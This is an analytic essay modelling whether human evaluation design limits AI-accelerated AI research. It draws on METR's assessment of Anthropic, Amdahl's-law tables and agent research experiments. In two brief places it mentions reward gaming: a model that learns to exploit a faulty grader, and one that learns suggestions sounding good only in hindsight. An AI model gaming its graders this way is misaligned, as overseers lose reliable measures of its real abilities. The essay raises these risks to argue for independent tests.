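The two scenarios look similar at first. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the illustrative model, research runs twice as fast when AI labour has grown 2.25-fold with the cap, or twofold without it. Nobody can measure AI's contribution precisely enough to tell 2.25 from 2. METR's estimate is also only loosely comparable with the model, because METR estimated how quickly capabilities improve, while the model's speed refers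 to rounds of research.

### Changing the share, σ and the audit burden

The table changes one assumption at a time. Loop strength remains 1.67 times AI's share, so a larger human evaluation share also weakens the loop from the start. In the audit rows, AI designs the evaluations and people only audit them.

| Change | Speed-up when *s* = 100 | *s* when acceleration ends | Research speed at that point |
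|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 6 | 4 |
| Human evaluation share of 5% | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| Human evaluation share of 20% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Human evaluation share of 40% | 2.5 | Never accelerates | |
| σ = 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| σ = 0.75 | 39 | 216 | 64 |
| σ = 1 | 63 | Never ends | |
| Audits take 50% of the original evaluation effort | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| Audits take 10% | 50 | 67 | 40 |
| Audits take 1% | 91 | 667 | 400 |

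When σ is 0.5, halving the work that people still do doubles the maximum speed of research, whether that work is designing targets or auditing them. Cutting the human evaluation share from 10% to 5% has almost the same effect as having AI design all the evaluations while people spend half the original effort on audits.

Even audits that stay small for a long time can end the acceleration. At 10% of the original effort, they take only 1% of the original research time, and acceleration lasts until research runs 40 times as fast. That speedup may be enough for AI to learn to do the audits too. If it isn't, the outcome is the same as with a larger cap, but later.

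The result is most sensitive to σ. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 means that acceleration ends after AI labour has grown 216-fold instead of sixfold. If σ is 1, AI's share stays at 90% however much its labour grows, so loop strength stays at 1.5 and human evaluation never stops the acceleration.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, offers indirect evidence against a very low σ. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that they now divide their time sensibly between coding and other research. If σ between the two were 0.3, they would have moved most of their time to the work that AI didn't speed up, leaving 3.5% for coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to write it 114 times as fast. If σ were 0.5, they would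 spend 17% of their time coding and write code 23 times as fast. Kwa thinks the real speed-up is smaller than that and the real share of time larger, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

The argument depends on how much the extra code is worth. Kwa roughly estimates that AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function, which would reduce the real increase from eightfold to about 4.4-fold. By his formulas, a σ of 0.3 would then require coding to be only about 20 times as fast, so the speed-up would no longer rule out that value. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Coding also differs from evaluation design, although both include writing tests. A researcher may be able to replace some analysis with more code but still be unable to replace a missing success criterion.

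The result also depends on the assumed loop strength. With Chan and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 1.9 in place of 1.67, acceleration ends when research runs between 1.7 and 4.7 times as fast. If the loop is as weak as Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies, removing the cap would raise its strength from 0.6 to about 0.67, which is still too low for acceleration.

### When computing power is the tighter limit

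The model so far doesn't include the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. Suppose that experimental computing power is fixed, that this wait takes up some of the 90 days of other work, and that AI can't shorten it. Everything else again becomes 100 times as fast.

| Original days spent waiting for experiments | Speed-up with human evaluation | Speed-up with AI evaluation | Gain from removing the evaluation cap |
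|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 100 | 10.9 times |
| 1 | 8.4 | 50 | 6.0 times |
| 5 | 6.3 | 17 | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |

If experiments take half of the original time, fully automating evaluation design speeds up research by only 20%. But with a one-day wait, evaluation is by far the tighter limit, and extra chips would barely speed up research.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The copies could do anything an employee can do with a computer, including evaluation design. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in mental work would make AI progress perhaps 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the running time of experiments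 as the main constraint.

Under Amdahl's law, those guesses mean that between 5% and 50% of the original work would not speed up. If all of that work consists of waiting for experiments, removing the evaluation cap makes research 1.2 to 2.7 times as fast. The interviews took place in March 2024 with people the interviewers already knew, and the researchers stressed their uncertainty.

If people design the next round's targets while the current experiments run, ten days of evaluation design adds no delay when the experiments take 20 days. Automating evaluation would then not shorten the round until the experiments took less than ten days.

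Fixed computing power also shortens the acceleration. When σ is 0.5, research stops accelerating once its speed reaches 0.4 divided by the share of the original time that doesn't speed up. With ten days of human evaluation and a five-day wait, acceleration stops at 2.7 times the original speed, compared with eight times if AI does the evaluation. With a 50-day wait, research doesn't accelerate at all, whether humans or AI do the evaluation.

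The table assumes that nothing can replace missing computing power. Kwa cites a more lenient formula from Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply in the debate over *AI 2027* appeared earlier:

Research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the speed of research with fixed computing power requires labour to become about 3.5 times as productive. If evaluation design is 10% of labour, the evaluation cap limits labour to 9.2 times its original output and research to 3.4 times its original speed. Without the cap, labour output rises 100-fold and research runs almost 13 times as fast, so automating evaluation matters a lot. With the same weights but a σ of 0.5 between labour and computing power, research would run 2.0 times as fast with the cap and 2.2 times as fast without it, so automating evaluation would hardly matter.

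There isn't enough evidence to choose between these versions. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing power, and call its findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That shows how much laboratories value experiments, but not whether more labour could make up for fewer experiments.

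They suggest experiments that vary the two inputs, or the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either. Managers could also estimate how much more progress they would make with twice as many evaluators.

Computing power isn't fixed either. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, or ninefold over two years. If a 20-day wait shrank in proportion, to about two days, research would run 7.7 times as fast with human evaluation and 33 times as fast without it. Removing the evaluation cap would then speed up research by a factor of 4.3, up from 1.5, so growth in computing power can make evaluation the main limit again. The wait will shrink less if better models require larger experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do.

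The researchers in the Forethought interviews said AI could also reduce the wait by catching subtle mistakes before an experiment starts, stopping unpromising runs early and testing ideas on smaller models. One noted that fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model, needs little computing power and is limited more by talent. All of this makes evaluation relatively more important. Small experiments have limits, though, because some methods work only at large scale.

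Nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell which limit is tighter today. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. According to Infobae, METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, says the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

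### How a laboratory could move the cap

A laboratory that runs short of targets will respond to the cap, perhaps by hiring evaluators, stockpiling targets or turning to research that is easier to score. The figures for these responses come from the model, not from records of what laboratories have done.

**Hiring.** If the laboratory can move its budget freely between evaluation design and other work, and wages don't rise, acceleration lasts until AI labour is 36 times as productive and research runs 16 times as fast, instead of ending when AI labour is six times as productive and research runs four times as fast. The laboratory then spends 40% of its budget on evaluation design, up from 10%. With equally productive AI but no extra evaluators, research would run only eight times as fast.

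If new evaluators duplicated one another's work, so that four times the spending produced only twice as many sound targets, research would run about 11 times as fast instead of 16 times. The new evaluators also have to be ready in time. AI labour grows 100-fold in just over two years in the uncapped scenario, and a laboratory that started recruiting only when targets ran short could spend much of that period finding and training people.

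The size of the stockpile a laboratory needs depends on how much progress it makes in each round. If every round adds 10% to AI labour, growing from six times the original amount to 100 times takes about 30 rounds. Work other than human evaluation takes about 155 days in total over those rounds, and human evaluation adds another 300 days if research has to wait for it.

People can make 15 batches of targets during the 155 days, so a stockpile of 15 more would remove the wait. Making the stockpile would take about 150 days, and a laboratory could plausibly do everything except the final calibration in advance. If each round adds only 1%, the same growth takes about 283 rounds and requires a stockpile of about 140 batches, or nearly four years of work. Stockpiling therefore suits a short takeoff made up of large steps better than a long series of small ones.

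**Turning to work that is easy to score.** A 10% share of time for human evaluation design can be an average across very different kinds of research. Suppose half of a laboratory's research concerns things a program can score, such as training speed, and human evaluation design takes 1% of the time there. In the other half, which includes abilities such as giving business advice, it takes 19%.

| | Easily scored research | Other research |
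|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation share | 1% | 19% |
| Speed-up when *s* = 100 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 5.3 |
| Research speed when acceleration ends, if each half has its own loop | 40 | 2.1 |

The laboratory gets more progress per month by moving people and computing power to the easily scored half. If that half includes the work that improves AI research, narrow capabilities can keep accelerating long after the average share of 10% would have stopped them. Broad capabilities gain from this at first, because better AI also speeds up the rest of the work on them. But research on them can't run more than 5.3 times as fast while people still have to do the same evaluation.

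Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to show self-sustaining acceleration in the near term. They suggest AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly.

A laboratory that shifts its research in this way may appear to have escaped the cap. Benchmarks mostly contain work that is easy to score, so they would capture the fast half of the research and miss much of the slow half. Infobae reports that METR gives a similar warning about its estimate for Anthropic, saying that the index behind it measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

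## Checking the scenarios against evidence from AI research

Evidence from inside AI laboratories could help tell the capped and uncapped scenarios apart before their speeds diverge, provided a modeller decides in advance what evidence each scenario should produce.

### What each scenario predicts

If human evaluation design is holding research back, we should see laboratories spending a growing share of their budgets and staff time on it. Agents should sometimes sit idle until people give them a usable target, and finished experiments should sometimes wait for a person's verdict. Abilities that a program can score should improve faster than abilities that only an expert can judge.

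By Amdahl's law, human evaluation design takes a growing share of each research round as the rest of the work speeds up. If it took a fraction *f* of the original round and research now runs *S* times as fast, it takes *f* × *S* of each round, assuming the time it needs hasn't changed. A 10% share becomes 20% when research runs twice as fast and 50% when it runs five times as fast.

If AI is removing the limit instead, human hours per usable target should fall, and models trained on AI-written targets should keep improving on independent tests. A modeller needs to see both, because a laboratory that stopped checking its targets would also save human hours. The tests need to be independent because a model that had learned to exploit a faulty grader would also score higher on its developer's own tests. The best evidence so far comes from the small models described earlier, which trained on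 generated software faults and then did better on human-made benchmarks.

Several of these observations have other explanations. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments would suggest a bottleneck only if that budget were growing faster than its other spending. Idle researchers may be waiting for computing power. AI may progress fastest on easily scored work because it isn't yet good at open-ended research, regardless of how well people can judge the results.

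### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of a leading laboratory's research speed. A team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use.

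Their main measurement compares how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, grew before and after October 2025. Growth became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

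The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that with only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

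METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. It thinks other causes also contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do.

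The arrangement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Some important findings did depend on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers go faster.

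NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and tokens. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a rapid acceleration, so they didn't set out to confirm one. These are reasons to trust METR's judgement, but they don't let anyone else check it, and NDTV mentions disagreements within the team.

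The redacted analysis of bottlenecks would have been the most useful part for modeling evaluation design. METR publicly concluded that it saw no major obstacle in the next year. That conclusion doesn't list evaluation targets separately, although a shortage of them could count as a shortage of data. METR also changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study, so its conclusion is only weak evidence against a cap.

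The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration on easily verified tasks may not extend to "messy" ones. A binding cap would produce that pattern. But METR did not measure it, and an index of well-specified tasks can't show whether messy work has fallen behind.

### What a doubling can rule out

If people do a fixed amount of evaluation without help from AI, then by Amdahl's ceiling of 1/*f*, a measured speed-up of *S* means that *f*, the human evaluation share, was at most 1/*S*. A speed-up of 2 excludes only shares above 50%. For speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's plausible range, the limits are 77% and 33%.

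If AI provided only 80% of the extra speed and the rest came from better ideas that increased the gain per round, the relevant speed-up is 1.8 and the limit rises to 56%. The shares of working hours in the earlier worked example, 10% to 54%, are all below that limit.

The table shows how different the situation could be after the same doubling.

| Original human evaluation share | Speed-up of other work needed for a doubling | Evaluation's share of each round afterwards | Further speed-up possible |
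|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 times | 10% | 10 times |
| 10% | 2.25 times | 20% | 5 times |
| 30% | 3.5 times | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 45% | 11 times | 90% | 1.1 times |

Research has barely begun to accelerate in the first row and is almost at its ceiling in the last. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI needs no human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that Anthropic is not in one of the lower rows, but the doubling alone can't establish that.

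A reliable figure for how much AI speeds up work other than evaluation would help to identify which row applies. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI makes them 12 times as productive, and this applied to everything except evaluation, an overall doubling of speed would imply a human evaluation share of 45%. With a fourfold gain, the median answer in Anthropic's survey from March 2026, the share would be 33%. But the unaccelerated part would also include waiting for experiments, and the staff may have overestimated their gains. Either a bottleneck or careless survey answers would produce a large gap between individual and company-wide gains.

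The 50% limit assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. If σ is 0.25, a doubling rules out shares above 12.5%. If it is 0.75, a doubling rules out only shares above 79%, and if it is 1, it rules out none. With σ at 0.5, the limit rises to 75% if the laboratory has increased its evaluation work by 50%, and every share is possible if it has doubled that work. METR saw Anthropic's headcount, but laboratories don't publish how much staff time goes into evaluation design.

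Code output allows a similar calculation. A commenter on Kwa's post considered researchers who originally spent half their time on work other than coding. If nothing could replace that work and they divided their time sensibly, they would at most double their code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code. Either the bottleneck was less strict than in this example, or much of the extra code added little to research. Similarly, if a laboratory ran far more experiments than its supply of targets seemed to allow, some experiments might need no new target, or the laboratory might be collecting results that it can't interpret.

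### When checking falls behind

There is better evidence that evaluation for measurement has fallen behind. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

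Anthropic was therefore running short of tasks that could measure its models while, by METR's estimate, the models were improving unusually fast. The shortage made the company less sure how fast they were improving but did not visibly slow them. This is evidence against a strict cap on speed from a lack of measurement targets, at least over a few months. It is only weak evidence about training targets, because Anthropic may have had plenty of those. Abilities that nobody was measuring could also have stopped improving without affecting the index.

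Review of finished work has caused more obvious delays. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of the company's code, and explains this by Amdahl's law. Anthropic responded by having Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. It tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

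Those bugs had all reached the public product, so human reviewers had missed them. The test shows that AI can add to human review, but not how many bugs would get through if people stopped reviewing. Anthropic also gives no figure for how long code waits for a reviewer. Code review resembles grading, but it concerns whether one change is safe to use. A laboratory could automate most of it and still need people to design tests for new abilities.

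Anthropic's staff have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. This backlog could mean that people can't evaluate ideas quickly enough, but it would also build up if computing power were scarce.

### Research with a measurable result

Some experiments measure single steps of AI research. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't represent speed-ups in real training.

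People designed the goal and the checks once, and the same test still distinguished better models from worse ones a year later. Human evaluation design should matter least in this kind of research. Progress here should be rapid in both scenarios, because other kinds of work limit the speed of takeoff.

The Anthropic project mentioned in the first section, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, used a fixed scale that ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The two researchers closed 23% of that gap, while the AI agents closed 97% for about $18,000 of computing, or roughly $22 for each hour they worked. The agents designed all the experiments, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

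This result gives some support to the idea of a cap. The agents left only three percentage points to gain, so they would need another target to continue. The findings also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which suggests that the next target should be closer to real training. But one project can't show how long people would take to design that target, or whether AI could design it.

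In Epoch AI's test of October 2026, described in the first section, agents achieved only 15% of the gains from the human technique. The obstacle was probably the research itself, because a way to measure success already existed. This suggests that failure at harder research doesn't always mean good graders are missing.

### Comparing research decisions

Anthropic also tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful detour in real research sessions between January and March 2026. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

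If the comparisons were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two models is about six percentage points, so the 13-point improvement is probably real. However, Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% win rate doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview, it would win most comparisons overall only if researchers had gone wrong in more than two-thirds of all moments.

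How Anthropic built the test may matter more for the supply of targets than the score does. The situations came from ordinary work, and later events helped to show which choices had been poor, so nobody had to invent research problems. A laboratory could extract many such targets from its records, with few human hours for each. This would help to remove the limit on a skill that is otherwise hard to grade.

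The judge is the weak point because it could see the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. Anthropic doesn't report how often the judge agreed with experienced researchers. A model trained on the judge's verdicts might learn to make suggestions that sound sensible in hindsight, and only new experiments would show whether they worked.

### Shadow evaluations

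The most demanding of these experiments used people to grade entire research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shadow evaluation", in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data entering a model for tables no longer matches what the model expects.

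Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had five days, later extended by 24 hours. It received $3,000 of credits for running models and separate credits for running experiments on graphics chips. The authors set the questions without hinting at a promising approach. They graded the two papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference, on a scale from 1 to 6, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1.

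The agents debugged their equipment and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help, but they failed at interpreting the results. Both began with ambitious ideas but gave them up after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent, although neither paper met the agent's own standard.

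AI reviewers had told the agents so repeatedly. One reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the authors later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't redesign their experiments. They could also use three outside reviewing tools. One recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

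Weak research is enough to explain the rejections, because the agents received correct warnings and couldn't make good use of them. The evaluation may have been weak too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. A reviewer that always rejects would have agreed with them both times, but its verdicts would be useless as a training signal.

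Testing the reviewer on a mix of good and bad papers would show which it was, but only if someone already knew which papers were good. Ordinary peer review is an unreliable guide. NeurIPS, where the authors had submitted their papers, has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

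The authors' judgements are probably better, because they had spent months on the same questions, but getting them takes much more expert time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because careful grading takes an expert several days. If agents worked ten times as fast, they would finish in about 14 hours instead of six days, and grading would take longer than the research. Papers also quickly stop being useful as tests. One of the two has since become public, so a new agent could now look up the findings.

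This is the clearest example here of how human evaluation could limit research, but it is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Both models are older than the unreleased ones in METR's assessment, so newer agents might write papers good enough to test the reviewers properly.

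### Where the targets and scores came from

| Task | Who set the target | What provided the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Anthropic's staff | A timer and correctness checks | About 52 times as fast |
| Supervising a stronger model | Anthropic's staff | Measured performance, with a human-designed rubric | 97% of the gap closed |
| Inventing a training technique | Epoch AI, using a human-authored paper | Measured gain | 15% of the human technique's gains |
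| Choosing the next research step | Anthropic's staff, using past sessions | Another Claude | 64% or about 20%, depending on the human choice |
| Answering an open research question | The authors of unpublished papers | The same authors | Two rejections |

People chose the target in all five experiments, which matches the division of work in the UK AI Security Institute's primer of November 2026. The experiments therefore show how well AI pursues targets, but provide little evidence about whether it can take over choosing them. Even if AI had succeeded completely in all five, human evaluation design could still limit the speed of takeoff.

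AI did best in two of the three cases with a measured score. This fits the idea that human evaluation design caps the speed of takeoff, but it also fits the view that AI will master well-defined research first and the rest later. Epoch AI's test weakens the pattern, because AI did poorly there despite the measurable score.

### How much research needs expert judgement

The two views differ partly over how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much comes from such research and how much from improving well-specified metrics. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It suggests that setting the direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work.

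If people still had to do between 1% and 9% of the original work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed to between 100 and 11 times the original. Anthropic uses the percentage to illustrate an argument and hasn't published a measurement of it.

The ceiling on speedup depends heavily on how much research is open-ended. Suppose human evaluation takes half of the time in open-ended research and 1% in the rest. If a tenth of research is open-ended, human evaluation takes about 6% of the time overall, and the ceiling is 17 times the current speed. If half of research is open-ended, it takes about 26%, and the ceiling falls to four times.

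Anthropic also describes a future in which AI designs its own successors, computing power determines the pace, and people mainly work on oversight, validation and verification. Computing power can determine the pace only if research doesn't have to wait for human checks. A laboratory that required human approval for each new model would keep some human time in every cycle, even if AI did all the research.

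Measuring how much of each research round a laboratory spends on evaluation, at two different research speeds, would distinguish the scenarios better than another estimate of its overall speed. If unaided human evaluation takes 20% of each round at twice the original speed, it should take 40% at four times the original speed. If AI speeds up evaluation as much as everything else, the share should stay the same. The laboratory would also need independent tests to confirm that it hadn't saved time by checking less.

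A rising share wouldn't show that more targets would help, since better agents or more computing power might help just as much. To find out, a laboratory could pay for many more expert-made targets in one messy field, such as business advice, and leave a similar field alone. Faster progress in the first field would show that a shortage of targets had been holding it back. In a statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own report on its speed of progress within weeks. Figures for how many hours staff spend on evaluation and how long finished experiments wait to be judged would reveal little about Anthropic's training methods, and would let outsiders begin the first of these comparisons.
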